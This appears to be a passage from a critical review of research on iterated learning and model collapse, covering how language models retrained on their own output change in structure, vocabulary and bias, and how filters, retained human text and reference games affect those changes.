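Mistral followed almost the same course without a filter, rising from 0.41 to 0.48 and then falling to 0.34. The variety of meanings barely changed during the early rise, so the rise doesn't seem to be a side effect of collapse.

Guo and colleagues also varied the temperature and the filter. This table shows LLaMA-2 after ten generations:

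| Condition | Structure | Regular verb forms | Variety of constructions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, temperature 0.5 | 0.24 | 92% | 2.61 |
| No filter, temperature 0.8 | 0.31 | 87% | 3.14 |
| No filter, temperature 1.0 | 0.37 | 81% | 3.52 |
| Random 70%, temperature 0.8 | 0.33 | 86% | 3.21 |
| Comprehension filter, temperature 0.8 | 0.48 | 71% | 4.28 |

At lower temperatures, the structure score peaked earlier and ended lower. It also peaked earlier, in the first or second generation, when each model learned from only 5,000 passages.

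Relearning made word endings more rule-like even as the structure of whole sentences broke down. Regular forms made up 62% of the tested verb forms in the original text, and their share rose throughout. By the third generation, the models wrote "wringed" instead of "wrung", while the much more common "went" mostly lasted until the tenth. German and Turkish verbs also became more regular.

Guo and colleagues tracked 50 sentence patterns and found that the rarest quarter kept only 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Mary who called" disappeared well before simple statements. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) similarly reports that surface markers become more common while deep syntax disappears.

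Two of the supporting statistics are weaker evidence than they appear. The abstract says the loss of irregular forms closely matches human data, with an R² of 0.94, but a figure caption shows that this number measures how well a curve fits the models' own results. The paper also treats a fall in the Zipf exponent from 1.07 to 0.82 as a sign of narrowing. A lower exponent means frequency drops more slowly from common words to rare ones, so the remaining words were used more evenly. The halving of the vocabulary, from 28,412 words to 14,209, is better evidence of narrowing.

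### What caused the early rise?

Guo and colleagues consider the rise and fall their most important result, because ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only a decline. Another possible explanation for the rise is that the first few generations cleaned up messy text. To test this, they started another chain from an artificial corpus with completely regular verbs and sentence patterns. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 by the third generation, then fell to 0.33.

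The fall is convincing, but the rise is only 0.02, and chains that started from ordinary text differed by more than that, ending between 0.29 and 0.33. The paper's summary of statistical tests doesn't list this rise separately. The control also makes only the first lessons regular. Each learner still starts with the pretrained model's ordinary English, which can reintroduce irregular sentences for later generations to remove.

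The sampling method is another possible cause. Low temperatures remove unusual sentences, which could raise the score before the loss of variety lowers it. The score also peaked in runs at a temperature of 1.0, but if those runs excluded the least likely tokens, they still favored common sentences. Sampling from all tokens at a temperature of 1.0 would be a better test.

The paper is also premature in calling the final scores an end point. The unfiltered score was still falling by about 0.02 per generation between generations 7 and 10, and the paper estimates that the chain would need 17 generations to get 95% of the way to a stable state.

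Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the random seeds. *Break Step* (2026) links the effects of recursive training to sampling noise that repeats, which can happen if the software reuses a seed.

### Does the filter supply communication?

The random filter kept as many passages as the comprehension filter but did no better than no filter, so the choice of passages must matter, not the amount of text. Guo and colleagues conclude that the comprehension filter provides the communicative pressure that a compositional language needs.

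The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether it could answer questions about the passage, whether the statements were consistent, and whether a summary kept the meaning. Incoherent writing fails all three tests, so the filter also selects for general quality. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* cites a finding that choosing text with a reward model can turn repeated retraining into a form of preference training, which would explain the result without communication playing a role. A scorer from another model family gave nearly the same result (0.47), but that only rules out a bias towards text from the same family. Filtering for the most fluent 70% of passages, with no comprehension test, would help separate the two explanations.

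The filter also judges each passage separately, so 35,000 clear versions of the same story could all pass.

The filtered text differed from human-written text. Its structure score stayed above the human average of 0.43 from the first generation on, its verbs became more regular, and it lost about a fifth of its vocabulary. The score had been declining since the fifth generation, so ten generations are too few to show that the filter prevents collapse permanently.

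### A proof that biases grow

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a more general account in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They treat each model as a Bayesian learner that always chooses the most probable hypothesis, and prove that after enough generations the chain settles on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior, or at least at a point where the prior levels off. If an interaction phase rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles on such a point among those that remain.

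The proof requires that all the learners share a prior, that the interaction phase removes every unsuitable hypothesis, and that each learner sees enough examples for averages to be reliable. The learner in generation *t* then chooses the hypothesis h that maximises

E[log p(d | h)] + (1/m) × log P₀(h)

Here *m* is the number of examples, P₀ is the prior, and the average is over data d from the previous hypothesis. The first term is highest when the learner keeps that hypothesis. It will therefore switch only if the new hypothesis has a high enough prior to make up for a worse fit:

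log P₀(hₜ) − log P₀(hₜ₋₁) ≥ m × KL

KL divergence measures how easily data can distinguish the two hypotheses, and it is never negative. The prior probability of the chosen hypothesis can therefore only rise or stay the same.

The inequality also shows how a chain can get stuck. If two codes for the four-object world differ in one message and speakers make errors 5% of the time, then with 20 examples the second code would need a prior about 160 million times as high as the first to replace it. Real chains can escape because a small sample sometimes favours the new code by chance, but the proof averages over samples and so leaves out this effect. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that too many examples slow the chain down.

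This theory is compatible with the rise and fall that Guo and colleagues found, although they say it doesn't predict it. In Ren and colleagues' version of the four-object simulation, simpler codes again have higher priors, and degenerate codes again take over without communication. A chain that moves steadily toward codes with higher priors could pass through compositional codes before reaching degenerate ones, so its structure score would rise and then fall.

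#### Biases in rules, acronyms and answers

Ren and colleagues also tested language models directly. In one task, a model was given examples of which combinations of objects turned on a light, and it wrote a rule for what each object did. It then used its rule to generate new examples for the next generation. The researchers created a bias by calling one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. In most conditions, rules in which the screen had no effect on the light became more common over the generations.

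Without checks, the final rules explained only 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples on average, depending on the model. When a program checked each rule against those examples, the averages rose to between 6.5 and 7.7. The share of chains that found the intended rule rose from 0–30% to 30–55%. The check filtered the rules and also brought the original data back in every generation.

In another task, models invented acronyms, starting from a list of 20. When four of the 20 were common words, common words made up 94% of the list by the end. Ren and colleagues then passed on only uncommon acronyms and report that this pushed the share of common words below its starting level. The filter did slow the bias towards common words, but their table shows the share falling below its starting level for only one of the five starting lists. It rose for three and stayed the same for the other.

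In the last experiment, a LLaMA-2-7B model was trained repeatedly on its own answers, which another model ranked for helpfulness. The answers became longer and longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping the answers helpful, but asking for very short ones made them much less helpful.

Other work also finds that chains exaggerate existing preferences. *The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026) reports a simulation, based on a pretrained model's output probabilities, in which the share of sentences with the subject before the verb rose from 92% to 99.8% in ten generations. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became steadily more right-leaning when trained on its own text.

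### Keeping the human text

A common remedy for model collapse is to add generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it. In iterated learning terms, every learner then also hears the first speaker. *Context Collapse* (2026), which includes a survey of this research, reports a proof that this limits how far the model can drift. It also reports a proof that a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even if only 0.1% of the data is synthetic. Both results can be true because a model can stop improving without getting much worse.

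Keeping the human text doesn't remove every bias. Wang tried three remedies, including this one, and political bias kept growing even when the remedies reduced collapse. Wang also linked collapse and bias growth to different sets of neurons. Stable text quality therefore doesn't show that a chain has stopped amplifying its biases.

### When language models have to communicate

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had language models play a reference game. Two copies of Llama 3 70B learned random words for 15 of 27 items, which varied in shape, colour and number. The words appeared in the prompt, so the models' weights never changed. The copies then took turns describing items to each other and naming all 27. In six chains of eight generations, each new pair learned from some of the previous pair's words.

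The languages became easier to learn, mostly after a single generation. But communication didn't improve over the generations, and the words became longer. The share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%. The slight rise in topographic similarity wasn't statistically significant, even though the researchers always passed on the vocabulary of whichever agent scored higher on it.

One language from before the chains began was both structured and ambiguous. It had the highest topographic similarity of the 15 initial simulations, with *pepi* meaning two and *pitite* meaning three. But *wipupepi* described two items of the third shape in any of the three colours.

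Guo and colleagues cite this study as an example of compression without communicative pressure, although the models did have to communicate. The pressure may have been too weak, since the only consequence of a failed round was a 0 instead of a 1 next to the word in the prompt, whereas the networks in earlier reference games changed their weights in response to rewards. The models also always chose their most probable word, which makes repetition more likely.

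In *Shaping Shared Languages*, 15 pairs of people played a version of the game, and 84% of their final words were distinct, compared with 62% for pairs of models. The game alone therefore doesn't explain why the models reuse so many words. Languages that people and models developed together were closer to the human ones. The study had no generations, so the difference arose during learning and play. Memory may be part of the explanation, because people have to remember the words, while the models can look up most of them in the prompt. *From Signals to Structure* (2026), which also studies language models with fixed weights, suggests that the design of their memory may determine whether they coordinate at all.
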